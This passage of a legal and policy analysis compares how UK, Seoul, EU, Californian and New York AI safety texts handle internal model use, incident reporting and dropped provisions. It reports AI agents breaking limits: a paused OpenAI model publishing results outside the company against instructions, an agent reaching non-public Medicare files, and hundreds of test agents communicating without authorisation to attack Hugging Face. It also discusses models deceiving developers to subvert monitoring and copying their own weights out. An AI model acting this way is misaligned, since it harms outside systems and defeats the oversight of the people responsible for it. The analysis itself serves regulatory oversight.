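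The report's timing remains a weakness because the company does not have to submit it until it places the model on the market, and can sometimes deliver the full version up to 15 business days later. If the Code had applied to GPT-4, the AI Office might not have read about the model's six months of internal use until they were over.

The Code is stricter once a report exists. The European Commission's text generally treats all the versions that contribute to a model's risk as one model, including the most advanced ones and those with few or no safeguards. A company therefore cannot leave an unrestricted in-house version out of its assessment just because customers get only the restricted one. It must also update the report if its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, for instance because of a near miss involving "the model or a similar model", so a failure in an unreleased model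 could oblige a company to reconsider one already on sale. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the update before releasing the new version, but if it keeps that version in-house, it needs to finish only within a reasonable time.

### Models that never reach the market

All of this assumes that the company will eventually release the model. If it never does, it is unclear whether the AI Act applies at all (Pistillo calls this an open question), and the Code cannot extend the Act's scope.

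The argument that the EU AI Act does not cover internal use before release rests on the Act's wording. The Act applies to providers who place general-purpose models on the EU market. Its definition of such a model, in Article 3(63), excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Act also applies when a provider puts an AI system "into service", which includes supplying it for the provider's own use in the Union, but the legislature did not include that phrase for models.

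Pistillo's best argument for coverage gets round this in three steps:

1. A model is of little use inside a company until engineers connect it to software, data and tools, which makes it part of an AI system.
2. When the company starts using that system itself, it puts the system into service.
3. Recital 97 of the Act provides that when a provider builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.

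He adds that the opposite reading would perversely have the Act cover in-house systems built on weak, specialised models but exempt those built on the most capable ones.

The argument is partly persuasive, but the same recital contains an exception that Pistillo quotes only in a footnote. The obligations for models "should in any case not apply" to purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. The words "in any case" suggest that the exception applies even to a model built into a system.

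The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as placed on the market if the company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. This guidance does not bind the courts, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidance.

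Whether the Act covers a model used inside the company therefore depends largely on the word "essential". An unreleased model that screens every answer from a chatbot on sale in Europe is probably essential to that product. One that ranks job applicants for a Dublin office affects people's rights. One that only works on problems in pure mathematics is probably outside the Act, because it is not essential to a product and does not affect people's rights. The use that worries researchers most, helping engineers train the company's next commercial model, is also one of the hardest to classify. The company could say that its engineers would have managed without the model, while a regulator could reply that the product would not exist in its present form without it.

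A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads this narrowly, because the Act treats product-oriented research separately. To distinguish the two, he looks to the EU's chemicals regulation, under which scientific research takes place in controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full production. By analogy, training a small model with a deliberate flaw to study it would count as scientific research, but using a model to improve the next product would not.

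The analogy is useful but far from decisive, since nobody has set an equivalent of the one-tonne limit for AI. Data protection law also supports the opposite conclusion because, as Pistillo acknowledges, its recitals call for a broad reading of scientific research that includes technological development and privately funded work. A company seeking the exemption would cite that law instead.

Article 2(8) separately exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where Pistillo works, takes this to mean the period before any deployment, internal or external. If that is right, the exemption ends when ordinary internal use begins. But a company decides what to call its own activities, so it could describe a long period of staff use as testing.

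It is also unclear what use "in the Union" means for a developer whose engineers and servers are mostly in California. Pistillo suggests that the Act could apply to a system used in-house abroad if the company shares its research output with staff in Europe, though the company could try to avoid this by keeping the work outside Europe.

### California's duties before and during internal use

SB 53 avoids most of these problems by naming internal use. Its definition of "deploy" covers only making a model available to third parties, so internal use does not trigger the public report on a model. The legislature wrote separate provisions for it instead. According to AGORA's copy, a large frontier developer must do three things:

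- describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and mitigations when it decides to use a model "extensively internally"
- describe how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight mechanisms
- send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it sets and communicates in writing

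These duties apply whether or not the company ever intends to release the model, which is a clear advantage over the EU Code.

The statute does not define "extensively". A company might have 5,000 employees drafting emails with one model and 20 researchers running another day and night to build its successor. The first use is more extensive by headcount, but the second probably carries more risk. A developer could reasonably choose either measure, but unless its framework explained the choice, readers would learn little from it about when a review takes place.

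The duty to manage risk from internal use has no such qualifier, so it covers the 20 researchers however the company counts. But it only requires the company to describe its approach. It does not bar the company from using a dangerous model, whereas the vetoed SB 1047 would have barred most uses where the risk was unreasonable.

The quarterly summary is the most concrete duty, but it has limits. It covers "any assessment" the developer has made, so a company that does few assessments will have little to report. The chapter gives the Office of Emergency Services no express power to demand the full assessment or order changes. It does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the ban is not limited to public statements, so a company could be penalized for sending the state a misleading summary.

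Quarterly summaries are also slow for a technology that changes this fast. If a model enters internal use the day after one summary, the state may not learn about it for three months. For a model that spent six months inside the company, as GPT-4 did, the state could expect about two summaries before release. This is still earlier than the report due to the AI Office.

### How a public duty became a confidential one

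The bill originally required developers to publicly disclose risk assessments of models they used internally. Wharton's analysis for the State Assembly, which covers the bill as amended on 5 September 2025, lists a change that removed this requirement and had developers send confidential summaries to the state instead. The same round of amendments deleted a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which would have provided an outside check on internal use.

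The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet still objected, calling reporting every three months unnecessary. The three industry groups also warned that criminals or foreign adversaries might obtain the summaries, and cited the governor's expert group, which had advised care in disclosing specific vulnerabilities. Anthropic supported the bill and mentioned the confidential summaries among the bill's requirements without objecting to them.

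The complaint about frequency is weak, because the enacted law lets a developer set another reasonable schedule. The security concern is stronger, because a summary might reveal what an unreleased model can do, which safeguards it lacks and where the company uses it. The legislature responded by requiring the office to limit access to staff with a specific need to know and by exempting the summaries from California's public records law.

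That protection goes further than the security concern requires. The expert group advised, as quoted in the industry letter, that companies could make general details of risks public without undermining security. SB 53 follows roughly that approach for released models, since companies publish summaries and redact what is sensitive. The office must also send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents. The statute requires neither public summaries nor an annual report for internal use. It expressly allows the state to pass incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor and federal authorities, but that provision does not mention internal-use summaries. As a result, legislators may find it hard to learn whether the duty they created is working.

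It is also unclear how much the office can do with the summaries it receives. Wharton reported an estimate that receiving them, reviewing incidents and doing related work might cost the office a few million dollars a year, depending on staffing. An office with few AI specialists could miss a serious warning in a summary.

### New York and Illinois

A New York framework should also cover internal use if the two states' requirements are as similar as Morrison Foerster found. The state's new supervisory office might use its rule-making power to ask for more information about such use.

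In Illinois, the annual audits under SB 315 could cover companies' internal use of models from 2028 at the earliest. If a company commits in its framework to testing a model before employees use it, an auditor can ask for the test results and the date employees first had access.

### OpenAI's paused model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes a case to which these provisions apply. The company had paused internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. During limited, monitored use, staff saw it take unwanted actions that the company's earlier tests had not caught. Once, it published results outside the company although staff had told it to post them only internally, and others used the results before OpenAI could take them down.

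OpenAI stopped access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model further and added monitoring that follows a whole task instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of the earlier situations. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged every action they missed to be low severity. It restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. These results are encouraging, but they rest on the company's own assessment of a small sample.

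The table lists what OpenAI would have been expected to do under each text, assuming that the model was large enough for the EU and Californian rules to apply.

| Text | Before internal use | After the failures | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper 2023 | Assess the risks and, if needed, strengthen security | Reduce access if a threshold is reached without the promised mitigations | The government, if the company follows the advice |
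| Seoul 2024 | Assess risks across the model's life | Follow its own process if a threshold is breached | No one specified for internal use |
| EU Code 2025, if the model is covered | Run lighter tests at its chosen trigger points | Use the model only if the risks are acceptable | The AI Office, by release |
| SB 53 2025 | Have a framework that covers internal use | Do what its framework promises | The state, through a confidential summary of any assessment |

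OpenAI paused, added safeguards, tested and resumed, a sequence that resembles Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, which OpenAI has signed. If OpenAI had found the risks unacceptable, the Code would also have required another full round of risk analysis, arguably with outside evaluators, and a decision based on OpenAI's risk tiers and a safety margin. Whether the Code applied depends partly on OpenAI's plans for the model. In any case, the Commission could not enforce the Act's obligations for such models until 2 August 2026, after OpenAI had restored access.

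SB 53 was already in force but did not itself require the pause. OpenAI described the use as limited, so the review required before "extensive" internal use may not have applied. The duty to cover models that circumvent oversight was directly relevant, and if OpenAI assessed the catastrophic risk, it had to give the state a summary. A separate, narrower test determines whether it also had to report an incident.

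OpenAI's post does not mention a report to any authority. The company may have made one without the public knowing, because California would keep an internal-use summary confidential. The public knows about the pause because OpenAI chose to describe it. Under SB 53, a company that had the same failures and never released the model could have kept them from the public.

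## Reporting incidents to the authorities

OpenAI's paused model once published results outside the company against instructions. A developer must report an event like that to a government only if the government counts it as an incident. Since 2023, incident reporting has gained more specificity than any other element. British officials suggested what a report might contain but set no deadline. The EU Code gives a company two, five, ten or 15 days depending on the harm, and California gives it 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency. But California's definition of an incident is so narrow that it probably did not cover the best-known AI incident of 2026.

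### British advice and a vague promise at Seoul

In 2023 the UK Government advised companies to report security incidents, safety incidents and near misses to the relevant authorities. An incident could be any compromise of the company's security, or any event in which an AI system "causes substantial harm or is close to doing so". The advice covered systems "deployed or not", so it included failures during internal use. Officials wanted the reports to help governments learn when incidents happen and anticipate later ones.

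A report could include where and when the incident happened, the people affected, the harm, the models involved, who was responsible for the response, and how the company might have avoided the incident. The paper suggested different levels of detail for different readers. Central AI authorities would get the full account, and security agencies might receive reports of some threats directly. Other developers would get selected details, and the public would get a high-level summary.

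The paper set no deadline, though it advised companies to report incidents as soon as possible if they pointed to more severe risks. It also did not define "substantial", so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether the same event needed a report.

The companies at Seoul promised only "to work toward information sharing", which AGORA's copy of the commitments lists as a best practice. The promise does not mention incidents or specify a recipient, so a company could claim to have kept it by sharing some testing methods with a competitor.

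### The EU Code's four deadlines

Under Commitment 9 of the EU Code, a signatory reports serious incidents to the AI Office and, where applicable, to national authorities. The European Commission's text sets the deadline for the first report according to what the model directly or indirectly caused:

- **Two days:** serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- **Five days:** a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack, the theft of model weights, or a model copying its own weights out of secure storage
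- **Ten days:** a person's death
- **15 days:** serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights

The period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to start it. The Code allows later reports only in "exceptional circumstances".

The two-, ten- and 15-day limits match those in Article 73 of the AI Act for high-risk AI systems, and the Code adds the five-day limit. A death has a longer deadline than a cyberattack, which makes sense because the authorities can often still contain the damage while an attack is under way.

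The added category creates a legal difficulty. Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident by the other harms on the list and does not mention cybersecurity breaches, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority. A signatory could therefore argue that a breach that caused none of those other harms was not a serious incident. The argument is not strong, because it would leave the five-day limit with little effect and the Code calls for interpretation in light of its purpose.

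The first report covers seven items: the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action the company recommends to the authorities. If the company does not yet know something, it must say so in the report, so an unfinished investigation does not justify a delay. Two items can follow later: an analysis of the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and any related pattern the company has found while monitoring the model.

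Until an incident is resolved, the company must update its report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident being "resolved", meaning the company has repaired the harm where possible and assessed and reduced the related risks. The Code sets no time limit for resolving an incident, so a company could file interim reports for a year or more before the final report is due.

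These deadlines apply only once a company discovers an incident, so the Code requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and other outsiders how to report problems. According to a recital, companies need records before anything goes wrong because the relevant information is often scattered and may be lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. The recital also states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

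Near misses have a smaller role in the Code than in the British paper. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not, and it sets no deadline for reporting one. Signatories consider near misses when identifying risks, and must reassess their framework if a near miss suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. A report on a serious incident should also include data on any near misses that seem connected to it. The AI Office may therefore learn of a near miss only after a related failure has hurt someone, unless the near miss led the company to update its report on the model.

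### California's four categories and how they narrowed

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Four kinds of event qualify. A comparison with the July 2025 version in Wharton's first committee analysis shows that lawmakers directly narrowed three of them in the months before the bill passed.

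| Event | July 2025 version | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation | Always reportable | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | Reportable | Reportable, under a changed definition of catastrophic risk |
| The developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, bodily injury or financial or property damage | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
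| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

In the second analysis, from September, Wharton listed the change among several that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Wharton said it limited certain categories to incidents "that actually result in harm". The lower casualty limit widened the definition of catastrophic risk, but other changes narrowed it. The July version had also covered harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct", not just a single incident, and models that merely assisted in a cyberattack.

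The new condition on stolen weights is the hardest to defend. If a criminal group copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under this category until it led to an injury. The injury might come months later, in another country, and the developer might never learn that its model was involved. Under the EU Code, a signatory would have five days to report a serious theft of this kind, even if no one had been harmed.

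The narrowing also weakens the 24-hour rule, which lawmakers added after the July version. The rule requires developers to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours about any critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But stolen weights or loss of control count as a critical safety incident only once someone has died or been injured. If people planning an attack had stolen weights, the rule as worded would not apply until someone was killed or injured.

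The committee seems to have expected the rule to cover more incidents. Wharton gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped develop a bioweapon. If nobody had released the weapon, none of the four categories would clearly apply. A developer would be reckless not to call the police, but the statute does not clearly require it to.

The law also leaves unclear how large a disaster the second category requires. "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" most naturally means harm from a disaster above the law's thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion. The Attorney General could argue that smaller harm counts if the event that caused it could easily have exceeded those thresholds. Only the deception category clearly applies before anyone is harmed. It is also the only category that could have covered OpenAI's paused model, and only if the model had deceived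 the company in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The whistleblower provisions of the same statute define "critical safety incident" slightly more broadly. They cover an incident involving model weights if it damages property, even if the model is not a frontier model. An employee's job may therefore include preventing incidents that the employer would not have to report.

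### What California receives and who can see it

A Californian report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description, and whether the incident involved internal use. The last item is useful because neither the British nor the European list includes it separately. However, California does not require the cause, the safeguards that failed or the developer's response, all of which the EU Code covers. A developer that learns more later "may" amend its report but does not have to.

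Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents. The governor's expert group had recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, according to Wharton. The state must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public. A user who sees a model behave alarmingly will also struggle to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, since that may depend on the developer's private assessment of catastrophic risk.

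California exempts the reports from its public records law because, according to the Legislature, they might contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. State officials must weigh the risks to trade secrets and security before passing the reports to other parts of government. In Europe, the AI Act's confidentiality rules apply to what companies send the AI Office. Only the British paper encourages companies to publish a summary of each incident.

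Under California's law, the Office of Emergency Services can also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer could then comply by following the federal standard, but would violate California law if it failed to meet that standard. Companies would not have to file the same report twice, and reporting would remain mandatory even if the federal standard were voluntary guidance.

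New York's deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days. The table compares the limits for a first report.

| Text | Deadline for the first report | In effect |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper 2023 | None, but as soon as possible for signs of severe risk | Voluntary |
| Seoul 2024 | No incident reporting | Voluntary |
| EU Code 2025 | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Obligations since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
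| SB 53 2025 | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | Since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, as amended 2026 | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The first version of New York's RAISE Act also had a 72-hour limit, and the rewrite kept it while removing much else. Developers can report an incident within three days but can seldom explain its cause that soon. A short deadline therefore works best with follow-up reports, which the EU Code requires and SB 53 makes optional.

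### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, between 10 and 40 days later. None of the European or American laws protects an Australian portal as such, but the case is a good test of what each would require if the portal were in its territory.

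In the EU, the incident would most likely count as a serious cybersecurity breach, which has a five-day reporting limit. Even if OpenAI had learned of the incident on 31 August, the report would have been due on 5 September, so a report on 10 September would have been late. The AI Office would also have had its enforcement powers by that deadline.

The main doubt is whether the breach was "serious", a term the Code does not define for this purpose. If the files contained patients' records, there would be a strong case for calling the breach serious, and the incident might also count as a breach of fundamental-rights rules, which has a 15-day reporting limit. If only that limit applied, a report on 10 September would have been in time only if OpenAI had found out on or after 26 August. If the files were harmless technical documents, there might have been no serious incident. Reading files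 does not by itself disrupt infrastructure, so the two-day limit would probably not have applied.

In California, OpenAI would probably have had nothing to report. No one is known to have been injured, and the harm was far below $1 billion as far as anyone knows. The only remaining ground is deception, which would require evidence that the agent had misled OpenAI itself, not just gotten into someone else's files, and that this deception showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

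New York's 72-hour deadline would have passed well before 10 September, whichever day in August it was counted from. But New York uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California, and if its definition of an incident is also close to California's, the shorter deadline would have made no difference. Under the British advice, OpenAI should have reported the case if it caused or nearly caused substantial harm, which is plausible for a health portal, but the advice sets no deadline.

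The delay between June and August may matter more than the delay that followed. Every deadline in these laws depends on what the company knows, so OpenAI could not have missed one during the two months it was unaware of the incident. Only the EU Code addresses this directly, by requiring companies to look for incidents. That duty would let the AI Office ask why OpenAI had taken so long to notice, but not fine it for a late report.

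### The Hugging Face breach

The second case is better documented. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) covers an attack on Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability and were supposed to stay isolated from one another. The testing organisation METR investigated independently and reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they had communicated without authorisation.

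| Text | Likely category | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| UK paper 2023 | Substantial harm, and a compromise of OpenAI's own controls | As soon as possible |
| Seoul 2024 | None | No deadline |
| EU Code 2025 | Serious cybersecurity breach | 25 July |
| SB 53 2025 | Deception of the developer, if any | 4 August |
| RAISE Act, had it been in force | Deception of the developer, if its definition follows California's | 23 July |

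The EU date assumes that the period began on 20 July, when OpenAI had good reason to suspect its agents. If the incident was still unresolved, an update was due by 22 August. If OpenAI treated it as resolved on 26 August, when it published its own account, the final report was due by 25 October. The Commission could not yet enforce the Act at the first deadline, but it could at the two later ones.

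OpenAI would find it hard to argue that an attack by hundreds of agents was not serious. It would have had a better argument if the agents ran on an unreleased model, which the AI Act may not cover even though the Code applies to serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle". The Act's definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity, but this is less likely to help OpenAI because Hugging Face could probably show harm to its property.

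The case fails almost all of SB 53's criteria for a reportable incident. OpenAI had lost control of its models in the ordinary sense, but nobody died or suffered a bodily injury. The damage was apparently far below $1 billion. Only the deception category might apply, because the agents had got around limits that OpenAI had placed on them and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception of OpenAI. However, breaking a rule is not the same as deceiving the person who made it, and the state would also have to show that the behaviour revealed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

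Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that the law did not cover the attack and that Senator Wiener, its author, called this a mistake. His view does not settle what the deception category means, but it suggests that the drafters expected little from it in a case like this. The July 2025 version would plausibly have covered the attack, because it included loss of control that damaged "rights in money or property", and cleaning up after a break-in costs money.

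Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that the company wanted the state to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would help with late discovery, since Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. But California would also have to change its definition of an incident to make such an attack reportable.

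### Narrow and wide triggers

Lawmakers have some good reasons to prefer narrow triggers. A duty that arises only after death or injury is easy to understand, and a company can train staff to recognise when it applies. It produces few reports, so a small state office can read each one carefully. It also limits how much sensitive information about model weaknesses accumulates in one government database, where an attacker might find it.

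The drawback is that the state learns about a danger only after it has hurt someone. That conflicts with the California Legislature's findings, in which it wrote that reporting should let the government respond if capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". Stolen weights and agents that attack outside companies are clear signs of such a threat, but a developer may not have to report either.

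The number of reports depends on what the reporting rule counts as an incident. If it counted every successful attempt to get a chatbot to break its rules, a developer with hundreds of millions of users might have thousands of incidents a day, and reviewers could miss serious warnings among trivial ones. A narrower rule might cover only events such as unauthorised access to weights or an agent entering a system it had no permission to use. If 20 developers each filed two such reports a week, the state would receive 2,080 a year. Reviewing them at two hours each would take 4,160 hours, or the working time of two or three people. An office could handle that if it could hire people who understood the reports.

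A narrower trigger can also be less clear, as happened when lawmakers narrowed two of the categories. The July version of the weights category required only that someone had gained unauthorised access, which a security team can usually establish. The enacted version also requires that the access resulted in an injury, which the developer may be unable to find out. Similarly, two experts could agree that a model had deceived its developer and still disagree about whether this showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". The EU Code's cybersecurity category is wide, but it is also unclear because it depends on the undefined word "serious".

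A more persuasive objection to wide triggers is that they may discourage companies from looking for incidents. A developer that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents, file more reports and appear less safe than a competitor that monitors little. Keeping reports confidential reduces this problem, as does the EU Code's recital that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. A legal duty to monitor would reduce it further, because a competitor that monitored too little would be breaking the law.

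The better design would require a short first report for a wide but concrete list of events, and a full investigation only for the serious ones. The July version of SB 53 was close to this for stolen weights and deception. To cover the Medicare case clearly, it would have needed another category for models that enter outside systems without permission. Companies could report near misses in a periodic summary instead of separate urgent reports, which would give regulators the early warning that the British paper called for without requiring them to respond to each one.

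Nobody outside government can yet compare these approaches by their results, because as of November 2026 there appears to be no published count of incident reports under either SB 53 or the EU Code. California's first annual report on critical safety incidents is due from January 2027, but it may cover very few incidents because the reporting triggers are so narrow. If it lists none, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had no incidents, failed to notice the ones they had, or had only incidents that the law did not require them to report.

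## Elements that were dropped, weakened or moved to other laws

California's legislators narrowed incident reporting but kept it. Several other parts of the British paper are missing from the later safety texts or survive only as an example or a recital. An element can disappear because another law covers it, because the new text deals only with catastrophic risks, or because opponents got it removed. Attributing a change to opponents requires evidence. A committee analyst recorded that lawmakers narrowed SB 53's incident categories to address opponents' concerns. Governor Hochul objected in writing to broad obligations, which is some evidence that opposition led New York to abandon its ban on releasing dangerous models. Most of the elements below have no such record.

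SB 53 does not require developers to do anything in this table.

| Element | UK paper 2023 | Seoul 2024 | EU Code 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated content | Research, watermarks and databases of outputs | A promise for audio and visual content | Watermarks as one example of a monitoring technique |
| Controls on training data | Audits before training, removal of harmful data, outside scrutiny | – | Filtering as one example of a mitigation, and checks for tampering |
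| Reports of faults from outsiders | A public process for eight kinds of fault | A promise to encourage reports | A channel for security issues, and protection for evaluators |
| Research on AI risks | Ten topics, and defensive tools | A promise to prioritise research on societal risks | Encouragement in a recital |
| Bias and other harms to society | Tests, data audits and research | Research only | Assessed in full only if the company finds them systemic |
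| Notice to government before training | A detailed account of the planned run | – | Nothing in the Code, but a short notice under the AI Act |

### Identifying AI-generated content

The UK Government treated identifiers of AI-generated content as one of its nine areas. It suggested research, watermarks that survive attempts to remove them, and databases of a model's outputs, which auditors and regulators could search. To protect users' privacy, a database could hold a hash of each output (a short string computed from the content) instead of the output itself.

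Text is the hardest material to mark. One method the paper describes is to make a model slightly more likely to choose certain words, which a reader won't notice but a detector can count. Suppose ordinary writing uses words from the favoured half of the vocabulary 50 percent of the time and the marked model uses them 60 percent of the time. If each word is independent, the gap is 0.2 × √n standard deviations for a text of n words. A 400-word text is then four standard deviations from ordinary writing, which is strong evidence. A 100-word post is only two, and a detector using that threshold would wrongly flag about one in 44 human posts. If someone has another model paraphrase the text and the share falls to 52 percent, the detector needs 10,000 words to reach four standard deviations.

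Officials knew about these limits and wrote that every identifier could be circumvented, but they thought that using several together would make deception harder. According to AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments, the companies promised mechanisms that let users understand whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, but the promise doesn't mention text. The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), drafted by independent experts, mentions watermarks once, as a way for a company to monitor how people use its model.

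Rules on marking AI-generated content have moved to other laws. Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable form, as far as is technically feasible. California passed its AI Transparency Act, which covers images, video and audio from widely used systems, a year before SB 53. Marking was optional in 2023 and is now a legal duty, so the safety texts alone don't show that governments are still interested in it.

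### Training data

Controls on training data seem to have moved in the same way, except for the part that matters most for safety. British officials advised companies to audit data before training for information that could make a model more dangerous, private information, bias, harmful content such as child abuse material, and misinformation. Biosecurity experts might spot material on biological weapons that an ordinary reviewer would miss. Officials also advised companies to audit the data customers use to fine-tune models, and to let outsiders examine training data, perhaps through synthetic copies with the sensitive parts removed.

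The paper acknowledged that filtering is only one layer of defence, because a model may work out a fact that the company removed from its data. Some harmful data is also useful, since a company can use labelled examples to train a model to refuse dangerous requests.

The Seoul commitments do not mention training data. The EU Code lists eight examples of safety mitigations, the first of which is filtering training data, such as data that might teach a model to write out reasoning that misrepresents how it reached its answer. Signatories can choose other mitigations if they are appropriate. Samwald and colleagues' appendix on security has a firmer provision, under which companies check training data for signs of tampering or use an alternative that achieves the same objective. This check protects a model from sabotage but would not remove dangerous material that is genuine, such as a textbook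 on pathogens.

Other European rules cover training data, but mostly for other purposes. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) links the AI Act's provisions on training data to copyright and transparency, and the code's final transparency chapter includes a Model Documentation Form (Sidley, *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). California's AB 2013 separately requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. Rightsholders can use such documents to learn what kind of material a company used, but these disclosure rules do not require anyone to search the data for weapons information. No later law clearly requires that search, and none of the drafting documents gives a reason.

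### Faults that outsiders find

A user who discovers how to make a model ignore its safeguards needs somewhere to report it. The UK Government recommended a public, easy-to-use process for eight kinds of fault:

- jailbreaks, which get round a model's safeguards
- prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads
- extraction of private data
- ways to misuse the model that the company has not addressed
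- behaviour that users do not want
- poisoned training data
- bias
- poor performance, such as a medical chatbot that gives wrong advice

The idea came from the software industry's practice of rewarding people who report bugs and publishing the details after a delay, which pressures the company to fix the problem. Officials saw two difficulties in applying this to AI models: publication could help attackers for years if nobody knows how to repair a fault, and it is hard to define in advance what counts as a fault. They therefore recommended that companies write protocols for deciding whom to tell, and suggested sharing general lessons publicly even where the details had to stay secret. They also recommended a legal safe harbour for security researchers, meaning a promise not to take them to court for reporting.

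At the Seoul summit, the companies promised to "incentivize third-party discovery and reporting of issues and vulnerabilities". A company could keep that promise by offering a cash reward, even if it had no policy for handling the reports.

The EU Code covers fewer kinds of reports from outsiders than the British paper, but is stronger on how some of those outsiders are treated. Signatories must provide secure channels for third parties to report security issues, or an equally effective alternative. A stolen password is a security issue and a biased answer is not, but a jailbreak could be argued either way. The Code lists bug bounties both as an example of monitoring and as a security measure to be used "as appropriate".

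The protection for evaluators who publish their findings goes further than the British safe harbour because it covers "legal or technical retaliation", so a company may not sue evaluators or block their accounts. The protection has conditions, such as that evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service or use the findings as a threat. The company must make its disclosure procedure public, and it can delay publication of findings beyond the usual 30 business days only where exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the systemic risk.

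The protection applies to independent external evaluators, and the surrounding text concerns people the company has selected and given access. A student who finds a jailbreak at home would struggle to claim that protection. SB 53 gives the student even less, because the public can report only critical safety incidents to the state, and a jailbreak that has not yet hurt anyone would rarely qualify.

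### Safety research and harms to society

In 2023 officials argued that frontier companies had a special responsibility for research because they have the models, the computing power and much of the expertise. The ten topics they listed range from interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, to fraud and false information. Officials said that a company that expects its model to cause a particular harm should try to build a defensive tool, such as a detector for abusive images, and may need to delay the release until the tool is ready. They also advised companies not to use expected criticism as a reason to refuse researchers access.

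In AGORA's copy, the Seoul text reduces the research element to a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks". In the EU Code, research is mostly a by-product of other requirements. A recital encourages companies to advance the state of the art, and the Code gives support for outside studies as one example of monitoring. However, a signatory whose evaluations must be at least state of the art will have to do or buy some research to keep up, so the research element was weakened less than the wording suggests.

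In California, part of the responsibility for safety research moved from companies to the state. SB 1047 would have created a public computing cluster called CalCompute. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) lists the study of safe and secure deployment of large models as the first objective for the cluster's planners. SB 53 kept a plan for the cluster but did not require developers to do research.

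The scope narrowed most clearly for societal harms. The British paper covered bias in model tests, data audits, vulnerability reports and research. It also called for companies to study effects on employment, democracy and the environment, and to use the results in their risk assessments. The EU Code lists discriminatory bias among the tendencies that may create systemic risk, but it requires a company to assess discrimination in full only if the company's own analysis finds that the risk is systemic. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of death, injury and property damage, so the definition would not cover a hiring model that unfairly rejected a million applicants.

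Anti-discrimination law still applies to the employer in that example, and the AI Act has separate rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment. Those rules mainly concern the hiring system and the people who use it. The 2023 advice was for the developer of the underlying model, who could correct a bias once for every product built on it.

### Notice before training

The British paper recommended that a company report to the government before training a model. The company would state where the computing power was and who supplied it, use smaller models to show that the full run was unlikely to be too dangerous, and set out its plans for testing. Officials could then have asked for changes before the company paid for the training run.

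At Seoul, the companies promised to share more detailed information with their home governments "as appropriate", but did not say when. Article 52(1) of the EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the criterion for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. The usual criterion is 10^25 FLOP of training computation.

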